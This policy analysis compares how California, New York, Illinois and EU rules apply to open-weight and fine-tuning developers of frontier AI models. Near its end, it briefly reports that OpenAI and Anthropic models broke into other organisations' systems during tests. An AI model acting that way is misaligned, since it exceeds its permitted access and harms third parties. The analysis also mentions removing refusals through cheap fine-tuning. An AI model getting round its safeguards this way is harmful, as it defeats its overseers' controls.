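Developers must follow their own frameworks, which could cause problems for an open developer that carelessly copies a closed competitor's. The copied framework might promise to monitor all use of the developer's models or suspend dangerous accounts, a promise it would break by publishing the weights. The developer can avoid this by writing a framework that relies on testing before release. Such a framework can comply with fewer safeguards because the law does not prescribe any particular ones.

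SB 53 also addresses marginal risk by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". An open developer can therefore cite textbooks and websites to show that a risk is excluded, but not other companies' models that already give the same help. This would be a serious restriction in a law that could block a release, but under SB 53 it affects only what the developer has to assess and disclose.

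### Whose compute counts?

Under SB 53, whether a company becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's open model depends on how two definitions interact.

The definition of a frontier model sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The total must include "computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The clause doesn't specify whose original training run counts, or whether the preceding model has to be the developer's own.

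The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. That computing power must meet the specifications for a frontier model, which include the counting clause. The person's own compute may therefore not be the only compute that matters, although the quoted words alone suggest that it is.

On a combined reading, the original training run counts no matter who carried it out. A company that uses 10^20 FLOP to fine-tune an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore be a frontier developer, although it contributed about one three-millionth of the compute. At Jack Clark's estimate of early-2024 prices, the fine-tuning would have cost about $70.

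On an own-compute reading, the same company has used only 10^20 FLOP, far below the threshold. This reading is also awkward when two companies contribute to a model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26, so the finished model may be a frontier model with no frontier developer to report on it.

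| Training | Total compute | Combined reading | Own-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second company adds 10^20 to a 3 × 10^26 model | 3.000001 × 10^26 | The second company is a frontier developer | The second company is not |
| A second company adds 2 × 10^25 to a 9 × 10^25 model | 1.1 × 10^26 | The second company is a frontier developer | Neither company is |
| One company does both stages, 9 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | It is a frontier developer | It is a frontier developer |
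| A second company adds 1.5 × 10^26 to a 3 × 10^26 model | 4.5 × 10^26 | Both companies are frontier developers | Both companies are frontier developers |

The own-compute reading seems better for California. It gives effect to the words "the person has used", which the combined reading makes nearly redundant. It also leaves the counting clause with a sensible purpose, which is to stop a developer from escaping the law by splitting its training into stages that each fall below the threshold. The legislature stated that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a rule triggered by $70 of computing would burden them.

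The combined reading still has support in the text. The clause requires the original run to be counted and makes no exception for a run by someone else. "A preceding foundation model" is also an odd phrase if the drafters meant only the developer's own earlier work. Courts must interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, and a regulator could argue that a model just over the threshold is equally dangerous whether one or two companies trained it.

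A court might exclude trivial fine-tuning, since the clause lists fine-tuning alongside "other material modifications", which suggests that only material fine-tuning counts. But someone who removes a model's refusals for a few dollars has arguably made a material change, so this reading wouldn't reliably exempt cheap fine-tuning.

In *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, a critic argued that only a developer's own compute counts. The critic emphasised that the definition concerns what "that person (not someone else)" has used, and concluded that companies fine-tuning other people's models have no obligations. A reader replied under the post that the bill contains no such exemption, quoted the clause on which compute counts, and asked why the original training run wouldn't be included. Neither opinion has official standing. The Assembly committee's September summary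 of the definitions doesn't settle the question because it omits that clause.

New York and Illinois copied the clause without explaining whose original run it covers. New York also copied California's definition of a frontier developer, but Illinois changed it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It omits California's phrase about what the person has used, and that phrase is the best textual argument for counting only a company's own compute. The same fine-tuning could therefore make a company a frontier developer in Illinois but not in California.

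In California, the legislature or a court would have to settle the question. The state's Department of Technology can't change the definitions, but by January 2027 it must recommend whether to update them, and it has to consider whether people can tell before training that the law will apply to them. A test case against a small fine-tuning developer is unlikely because the Attorney General can't seek civil penalties from one. An employee's retaliation claim could still raise the issue. New York may get an answer sooner because it has given its financial regulator power to make rules.

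The uncertainty matters most for large companies outside the AI industry. *More on SB 53* cites trade figures showing that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. If a bank of that size fine-tuned an open frontier model for its own staff, the combined reading would make it a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a framework and send California regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. Under the own-compute reading, it would have no obligations.

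### When a stranger modifies the model

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", without stating who must have modified it. The same critic argued that if a stranger modifies an open model, the original developer might have to update its report. The developer might not know about the change, and the person who made it could be anonymous or refuse to cooperate.

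The wording of the clause mostly resolves this objection. A frontier developer must publish the report before or while "deploying" the modified version, so the duty arises when the developer itself deploys something. A stranger who uploads a modified copy is the one deploying it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) likewise paraphrases the trigger as making a new or modified model available to a third party. The timing requirement also supports this reading, because an original developer can't publish a report before or during a release it doesn't know about.

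A large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides when "its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to require a new report. This wording gives the objection a little support because it doesn't specify who did the modifying. But the passage describes a procedure for complying with the reporting duty and doesn't create a separate one, so it is unlikely to extend that duty to modified models that other people release.

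The critic proposed adding a sentence to exclude changes by unaffiliated third parties. The final law has no such sentence, though drafters could easily have written one. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, referred when introduced to a model "that a large frontier developer has substantially modified". The law Illinois passed uses California's wording.

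An original developer would probably have to report on someone else's modifications in one situation, when it offers the modified version to customers through its own service. It would then be deploying a substantially modified version of its frontier model. That seems reasonable, since the developer would have chosen the version and could test it first.

If a third party modifies an open-weight model and keeps the new version private or publishes it independently of the original developer, the original developer has no duty to report on it. The third party may have one, but usually won't if only its own compute counts toward the threshold, because few people who fine-tune a model use more than 10^26 operations. This clearly limits open-weight developers' responsibilities, but it leaves the public without a report on a version that may behave very differently from the original.

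### New York's move away from restricting releases

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human intervention.

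The prohibition covered open releases because "deploying" included making a model foreseeably available for others to modify and copy. Before release, the developer also had to describe how it tested whether someone could misuse the model, modify it or use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk. As under SB 1047, if a model became dangerous once its refusals were removed, the developer would have found it harder to justify publishing the weights than selling filtered access.

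Under the bill, harm from another person's crime counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The original New York State Senate version, from March 2025, was stricter on developers. It required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely, which is much easier to show for a model that anyone can download.

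The 2025 bill also made distillation a legal trigger. A model could qualify as a frontier model in either of two ways:

- training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing
- someone made it by distilling a model of that size, at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

The definition of distillation covered any supervised learning technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The larger model could belong to another company, so a model trained on a competitor's output could be a frontier model even if its own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

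A developer that spent $5 million on distillation would have had to comply only if it was a "large developer", which required more than $100 million in total spending on computing for frontier models. A start-up that distilled one student model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. It would have had to make 17 of them, for $102 million, before the law applied to it. But a company that had already trained a $150 million model would have had to do the same safety work for a $6 million student as for the teacher model.

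The clause therefore mainly stopped large developers from treating their smaller distilled models as exempt. That could have affected open releases in particular, if a company kept its largest model private and published a distilled version. The clause had much less effect on small companies distilling other developers' models. The commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* said that opponents who warned of the burden on start-ups were wrong about who was covered, and that none of 9,000 start-ups would be affected.

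Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after agreeing changes with the legislature. She wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the 2025 provisions and replaced them with a law modelled on SB 53. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

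| | 2025 bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for the heavier duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | A frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Frontier models if computing cost more than $5 million and the teacher was large enough | No separate rule in the definitions |
| Models posing an unreasonable risk | Large developers could not deploy them | Developers must disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk |
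| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The penalty figures for the amended law come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer of an open-weight model therefore doesn't miss the deadline simply because someone misused a downloaded copy without the developer's knowledge.

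The amended law treats distillation as California's does. A student model trained on another model's outputs isn't a modification of that model in the ordinary sense, so the counting clause gives little reason to add the teacher's compute. If the student's own training takes 5 × 10^24 operations, it falls outside the law on either reading, even if it has learned much of what a frontier model can do. A company that fine-tunes the teacher's published weights with the same compute could fall within the law on the combined reading.

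The change from spending to revenue also helps open developers that earn little from their models. A laboratory that had spent $150 million on computing for frontier models but earned $50 million a year would have been a large developer under the 2025 bill. Under the amended law, it is an ordinary frontier developer with lighter duties. A company such as Meta does not benefit, because income from its other businesses counts toward the revenue test.

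### Illinois adds an annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives it as 7 July. The Act keeps the structure of SB 53 and the same $500 million threshold, and is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

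A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see the material it needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

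The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The auditor doesn't certify that a model is safe and has no duty to examine what others have made from published weights. An open developer can therefore pass the audit on the same terms as a closed one. Its audit may be simpler if its framework has no monitoring or account controls to check.

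The framework and audit duties start in 2028, but large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027. They must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. For other violations, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law gives victims no new right to sue.

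One record-keeping rule is hard to apply to open models. A developer must keep each full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. As with SB 1047's annual compliance statements, it's unclear when that period ends for published weights, so a cautious open developer might keep the reports indefinitely, though storing them costs very little.

The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. In amendments made by September, the legislature removed the audit requirement, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois's audit requirement starts two years earlier than California had planned, but applies only to companies above the $500 million threshold.

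### Evidence of burden so far

Only the California law is in force in October 2026. The New York filings and the Illinois fees and audits haven't started, so any spending on them has been for preparation. Estimates of the three laws' combined cost would have to rely largely on forecasts.

It's also hard to tell which open-weight developers SB 53 covers. California has no public register of them, and developers don't have to state in their transparency reports how much compute they used. By the usual formula, an open model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A company that is already a frontier developer because of a larger closed model can publish a smaller open model without a transparency report for it.

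Illinois will probably make this clearer, because the state must publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed statements. New York will require similar filings, according to the legislative tracking site BillTrack50. For now, official descriptions contain little about open models. For example, the Illinois Senate Democrats' press release *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* cites the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, which are closed models, to illustrate which companies are covered.

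The California legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks before SB 53, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. For a company that already had a framework, SB 53 should mostly add legal review, more regular updates and the risk of a penalty for breaking its own commitments. The finding doesn't distinguish open from closed developers, so it doesn't show whether open developers had more work left to do.

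The cost claims in the debate over SB 53 came without figures. The Assembly committee proposed the original $100 million revenue test in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, but its synopsis didn't estimate their compliance costs. *More on SB 53* also gave no figures when it called compliance programmes on this scale expensive and argued that the law's costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size. Illinois will charge companies for its own administrative costs, but the act doesn't set the amount.

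The official reports due from January 2027 won't fill this gap by themselves. California's Office of Emergency Services will report on safety incidents, the Attorney General on whistleblower complaints and the Department of Technology on SB 53's definitions. The law doesn't require any of these agencies to measure compliance costs or compare open developers with closed ones.

SB 53 does not require a developer that keeps its weights private to announce or explain that decision. Evidence that the law had stopped an open release would therefore have to come from the developer, preferably from documents written at the time. The law's text gives an open developer little reason to withhold weights, because it can comply by publishing what it knows and reporting what it discovers.

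The text gives more support to the complaint that the law requires too little. A laboratory with revenue of $400 million could train a frontier model, publish the weights and comply by issuing a seven-item report that contains no assessment of catastrophic risk. *More on SB 53*, a critique that considers the risks small, nevertheless points out that a model doesn't become safer because a small company trained it. The legislature partly conceded this when it wrote in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that California might then need another law.

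## The European Union's exemption for open-source models and its limits

The European Union (EU) AI Act has no revenue test like the $500 million one in the American state laws. Its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, depend on the model, so a small laboratory that gives its weights away can have the same duties as a large company. The Act exempts open-source developers from some of the paperwork if their licence is open enough and their model isn't among the most capable.

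The Act calls the responsible developer a provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and supplies it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. Offering a model's weights for download counts as supplying it, wherever the provider is based. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, and the definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that haven't reached the market. A guide on the Hugging Face site, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), accordingly treats research as a separate ground for exemption.

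The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats whatever a provider does to its own model after the main pre-training run as work on the same model. Read literally, this would let a company release a new version of a 2024 model in 2026 and wait until 2027 to comply.

### Which duties an open-source provider escapes

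Four of the duties below come from the Act's main list for providers, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces as it stood in July 2026. Article 54 adds the duty to appoint a representative, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

| Duty | Open-source provider, no systemic risk | Any provider, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
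| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | None | Required |
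| Assess and reduce systemic risks | None | Required |
| Track and report serious incidents | None | Required |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack | None | Required |

The exemption saves less work than the table suggests. To qualify, a provider has to publish the model's capabilities, limitations, types of input and output, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. This is much of the information it would otherwise have to give companies that use the model in their products. The provider saves more work by not having to prepare a file for the authorities on the training process, test results, computing resources and energy use. A provider outside the EU also saves the cost of a representative.

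The Commission keeps the other two duties in place because published weights reveal little about the training data. A copyright holder can't tell from the weights whether a developer trained on their books. Like any other provider, an open-source provider must also identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining.

### What counts as open-source

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the conditions for the exemption. They don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

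The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the provider loses the whole exemption. The guidelines give several examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or other non-commercial use
- a ban on passing on the model or its components
- a requirement for extra permission above a certain number of users
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

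A licence may require people to credit the original developer or to publish their own versions under comparable terms. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. This is hard to reconcile with another passage of the guidelines, which allows no restrictions on use besides attribution and sharing terms. Still, it lets a developer write a narrow ban on, for example, weapons work without losing the exemption.

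The provider also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Under the guidelines, charging includes requiring users to buy support to get access, or offering the model only on the provider's own website if that site carries paid ads. It also includes collecting personal data in exchange for access, unless the provider uses the data strictly for security. Optional paid services are allowed, so a company can publish its weights and sell a hosted version of the same model.

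Finally, the weights and the information on architecture and usage must be public. The Commission doesn't require developers to release training data or code, so its test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which most models fail on this point.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change, redistribute or sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. The licence grants all four rights the exemption requires, and the Commission accepts its one condition. DeepSeek sells access to a hosted version, but nobody has to buy it to use the weights. By the usual formula, training R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (37 billion parameters in use per token and 14.8 trillion tokens), a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission classifies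 R1 as a systemic-risk model anyway, DeepSeek must produce only the copyright policy and the training summary for it, by August 2027.

Meta's Llama 2 licence does not qualify for the exemption. It restricts companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and the guidelines list that kind of threshold as disqualifying. The licence also forbids using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. This restriction is commercial rather than safety-related, so it would probably disqualify the licence by itself. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model with roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission treats as indicating a general-purpose model. Although millions of people have treated the model as open-source, Meta must therefore provide the full documentation for it.

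### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act excuses open-source providers from transparency duties on the theory that they are already transparent. That theory doesn't apply to a model's dangers, since a fully documented model can still help someone build a weapon. Under Recital 104 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, openness isn't a sufficient reason to excuse the provider of a model that can be considered to present a systemic risk.

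A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk or learning that it will do so, which may happen before training starts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power matters for open releases because a model that uses only part of its parameters on each token can become very capable with compute well below the threshold, as R1 did.

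A provider can contest the classification, but it has to supply the evidence and must meet the duties while the Commission decides. It can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission treats that standard as changing over time, so the argument should get easier for a model just above 10^25 FLOP as the frontier advances. A provider can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough to avoid the classification. This treats open and closed developers alike at this stage, because a closed developer's filters don't count in its favor.

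The duties to reduce risks and report incidents work differently for an open developer, who doesn't control downloaded copies of the model. The guidelines treat the theft of model weights as a serious incident, but this category is meaningless once the developer has published the weights.

Risk assessment has to continue throughout the model's lifecycle, which under the guidelines includes its use. As with SB 1047's annual compliance statements, it's unclear when the lifecycle ends for published weights. However, the guidelines treat changes made by others separately, and a fine-tuning developer that makes a large enough change becomes a provider itself.

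### The Code of Practice on published weights

Article 55 is short, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Most of the chapter's commitments are the same for open and closed models, but several depend on how the developer plans to release the model.

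Under the chapter, safeguards should withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as fine-tuning attacks, and the developer should take its release strategy into account. If cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, those refusals might therefore be enough for a model behind an API but not for one with downloadable weights. The chapter's suggested measures include staged access, such as withholding the weights at first.

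Before putting the model on the market, a company that signs must use criteria it set in advance to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must reduce the risk, or restrict or withhold the model. This resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, except that the company writes its own criteria and the Commission reviews them.

The chapter also covers monitoring after release. Some of the methods it suggests suit open models, such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching software repositories and public forums. Others, such as analysing usage logs, work only for copies that the developer hosts. The chapter presents these methods as examples, so a developer of open models could sign without committing to methods it cannot use, though it would learn less about how people use its model.

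The Code's security commitments fit open release quite well. They end once the developer publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. Here the Code uses existing open models as a baseline, which California's SB 53 does not do in determining which information is already public.

### Do the duties assume a hosted service?

In 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future asked in a joint paper for requirements that recognised different ways of developing models, including open ones. Krikorian's more recent criticism of safety measures that work only on a company's own customers applies to the Code's usage logs and account restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues' worry about asymmetric burdens applies too, since only a closed developer can choose among all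 the suggested safeguards.

After its consultation in April and May 2025, the Commission raised the compute level at which it presumes that a model is general-purpose. It explained that the examples below 10^23 FLOP were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it didn't consider representative of what the Act should cover. The change removed some small open-source developers from the rules altogether, but didn't help developers of large open models.

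Because monitoring is weak after a model's release, supporters of stricter rules, such as those proposed in *AI Model Registries*, want stronger checks before it. They see the Code's attention to fine-tuning attacks as the minimum a regulator should require, and the exemption for models below the systemic-risk threshold as too generous. The Act didn't require anyone to test a model like R1 for dangerous abilities before publishing it.

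The complaint that the rules assume a hosted service is right about monitoring, because open developers have poorer tools for it. It is less convincing about safeguards. A rule based on whether a safeguard will survive release doesn't assume hosting, even though an open model's safeguards often won't survive. Whether the developer should then have to withhold the weights depends on the marginal risk, which neither the Act nor the guidelines provide a way to measure.

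The choices of Mistral and Meta don't settle whether the commitments are workable for developers who publish weights. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, is on the Commission's list of signatories. Its signature suggests that a company can publish weights and still consider the commitments workable. But Mistral also sells hosted models, and for those it can use the same safeguards as a closed developer.

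Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. He didn't claim that open-weight developers in particular couldn't comply.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't release Meta from any duty in the Act. Meta still has to show the Commission by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, such companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing can also reduce a fine.

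### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the power to evaluate extends to models that are not yet released. Evaluation is most useful at that stage for open-weight models, because a recall order couldn't reach copies people have already downloaded.

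Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million. A laboratory with €10 million in revenue could in theory be fined more than it earns in a year. SB 53's fines are capped at $1 million and apply only to large companies, so an open developer that makes little money from its models is far more exposed in Europe, at least on paper.

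The Commission has few people to do the work. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace of enforcement and the resources devoted to it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose law firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published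 a detailed training summary or taken part in informal talks with the Office.

Both sets matter to open developers. The exemption doesn't protect them from the second set, because the training summary is one of the two duties that open-source providers always keep. The first set includes questions about how providers monitor the use of their models, which a developer of downloadable weights can answer only in part. The Office's response to such answers will show whether it expects the same monitoring from every provider or accepts substitutes.

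The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests but didn't give their names or countries, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the news agency dpa that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, which she didn't name, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. Chinese developers favour open models more than American developers do, so the Office has very probably approached at least one open-weight provider, but it hasn't confirmed this. A request comes before any formal investigation and doesn't mean the company has broken the law.

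EU bodies are also examining Chinese open-weight models without involving their developers. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that the Commission's Joint Research Centre is running such models on its secure computers and has held no talks with their developers about special access. The EU's cybersecurity agency is also testing several, but relies on access from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the leading closed models. The Centre describes its work as a scientific comparison of models from several countries, so it isn't an enforcement action, but the AI Office could use the same method to test a published model whose developer doesn't respond to its letters.

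The best-known cases so far concern closed developers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in late November, both of which had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently announced no fine or recall against any provider of an open-weight model.

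## The European Union's one-third rule for fine-tuning developers

The EU AI Act places duties on a model's provider but doesn't settle who the provider is once someone else has fine-tuned the model. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, recognises that developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". Recital 109 adds that the developer's duties should then cover only the modification. Neither recital specifies how large a change must be to produce a new model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces the problem to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model, and cites Holtman and Chin on the possibility that some modified models are unregulated.

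If every fine-tune produced a new model, a small company that adjusted an open model for its customers would have the duties of a general-purpose provider. But if fine-tuning never produced a new model, a company could retrain an open model almost completely and have no duties for the result.

### The one-third test

The European Commission chose a position between these extremes in its July 2025 guidelines. A fine-tuning developer, which the guidelines call a "downstream modifier", becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission took the idea from its guide to EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

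Significance is hard to measure, so the guidelines add an indicator based on compute:

compute used for the modification ÷ compute used to train the original > 1/3

The EU test compares the modifier's compute with the original developer's, whereas California's counting clause may add the two together. Compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. In ordinary fine-tuning, the parameter count is the same for both runs and cancels out, so the test is whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

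In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS describes significant change to the model as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. The European Commission is firmer in its answers to common questions. It says developers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A developer below that level can therefore be fairly confident that it has no provider duties, but not certain, because the guidelines also call for case-by-case assessment.

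A developer that exceeds the one-third threshold has a provider's duties only if it also places the model on the EU market, so one that never supplies its fine-tuned model to anyone usually has none. Under the guidelines, however, the duties still apply if the developer's internal use of the model is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

### When the original compute is unknown

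A fine-tuning developer may not know how much compute went into the original model. If the original developer hasn't disclosed the figure and the fine-tuning developer can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold:

- one third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is a model with systemic risk
- one third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model.

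These fallback thresholds are usually much lower than a third of the original model's actual training compute. For an ordinary model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is 2 × 10^24, which is 60 times the fallback. If the original developer keeps its compute secret, fine-tuning developers can therefore fall under rules that would not have applied to them had it disclosed the figure. Secrecy can have the opposite effect only if the original model used less compute than the usual level for its class, for example if the Commission designated it as a systemic risk despite its low compute.

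Open weights make the fallbacks less likely to apply. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, and many developers publish the number of training tokens, so a fine-tuning developer can often estimate the original model's training compute. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30%, so a developer near the one-third threshold may still be unsure whether it has crossed it. If a developer estimates the original at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the true figure could be anywhere from 2.8 × 10^23 to 5.2 × 10^23.

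Some summaries present the fallbacks as the main rule. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, for example, lists one third of 10^23 and one third of 10^25 directly beneath the relative test, without explaining that they apply only when the original model's compute is unknown. A developer relying on this summary could wrongly conclude that it has duties.

### Three worked cases

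Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The start-up fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations, which takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the original compute. It would need more than 5 trillion tokens to pass one third. Even if the start-up didn't know how much compute the original training took, its fine-tuning would use only about 1/800 of the fallback threshold.

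In the second case, a company takes an open model with 20 billion parameters, which was trained on 10 trillion tokens using 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it on another 4 trillion tokens of scientific text and code. This takes 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 40% of the original compute, so the company becomes the provider of the new model. If it had stopped at 3 trillion tokens, it would have used 30% and had no duties.

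In the third case, a large company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. At Jack Clark's early-2024 price, the modification would cost about $21 million. The company uses three times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and if it had trained a new model from scratch with the same compute, it would have all the systemic-risk duties. But the modification uses less than one third of the original model's training compute, which is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company isn't a provider under the indicator.

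| Original model | Modification | Share of original | Result under the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.0007% | Not a provider |
| 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 40% | Provider, without systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 30% | Not a provider |
| 10^26 FLOP, but unknown to the modifier | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Unknown | Provider, with systemic risk |

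The last two rows describe the same change to the same model and differ only in what the fine-tuning developer could find out about the original.

Different people often modify the same open model in turn, and the guidelines don't explain how to count these successive modifications. If three unrelated companies each add 30% of the original compute, the final model has had nearly twice the original training compute, yet none of the companies has passed one third. Merging raises a similar problem, because averaging the weights of two models takes almost no compute. For judging systemic risk, the guidelines include the compute behind all the merged weights, but they don't specify whether the second model's compute counts as part of a modification to the first.

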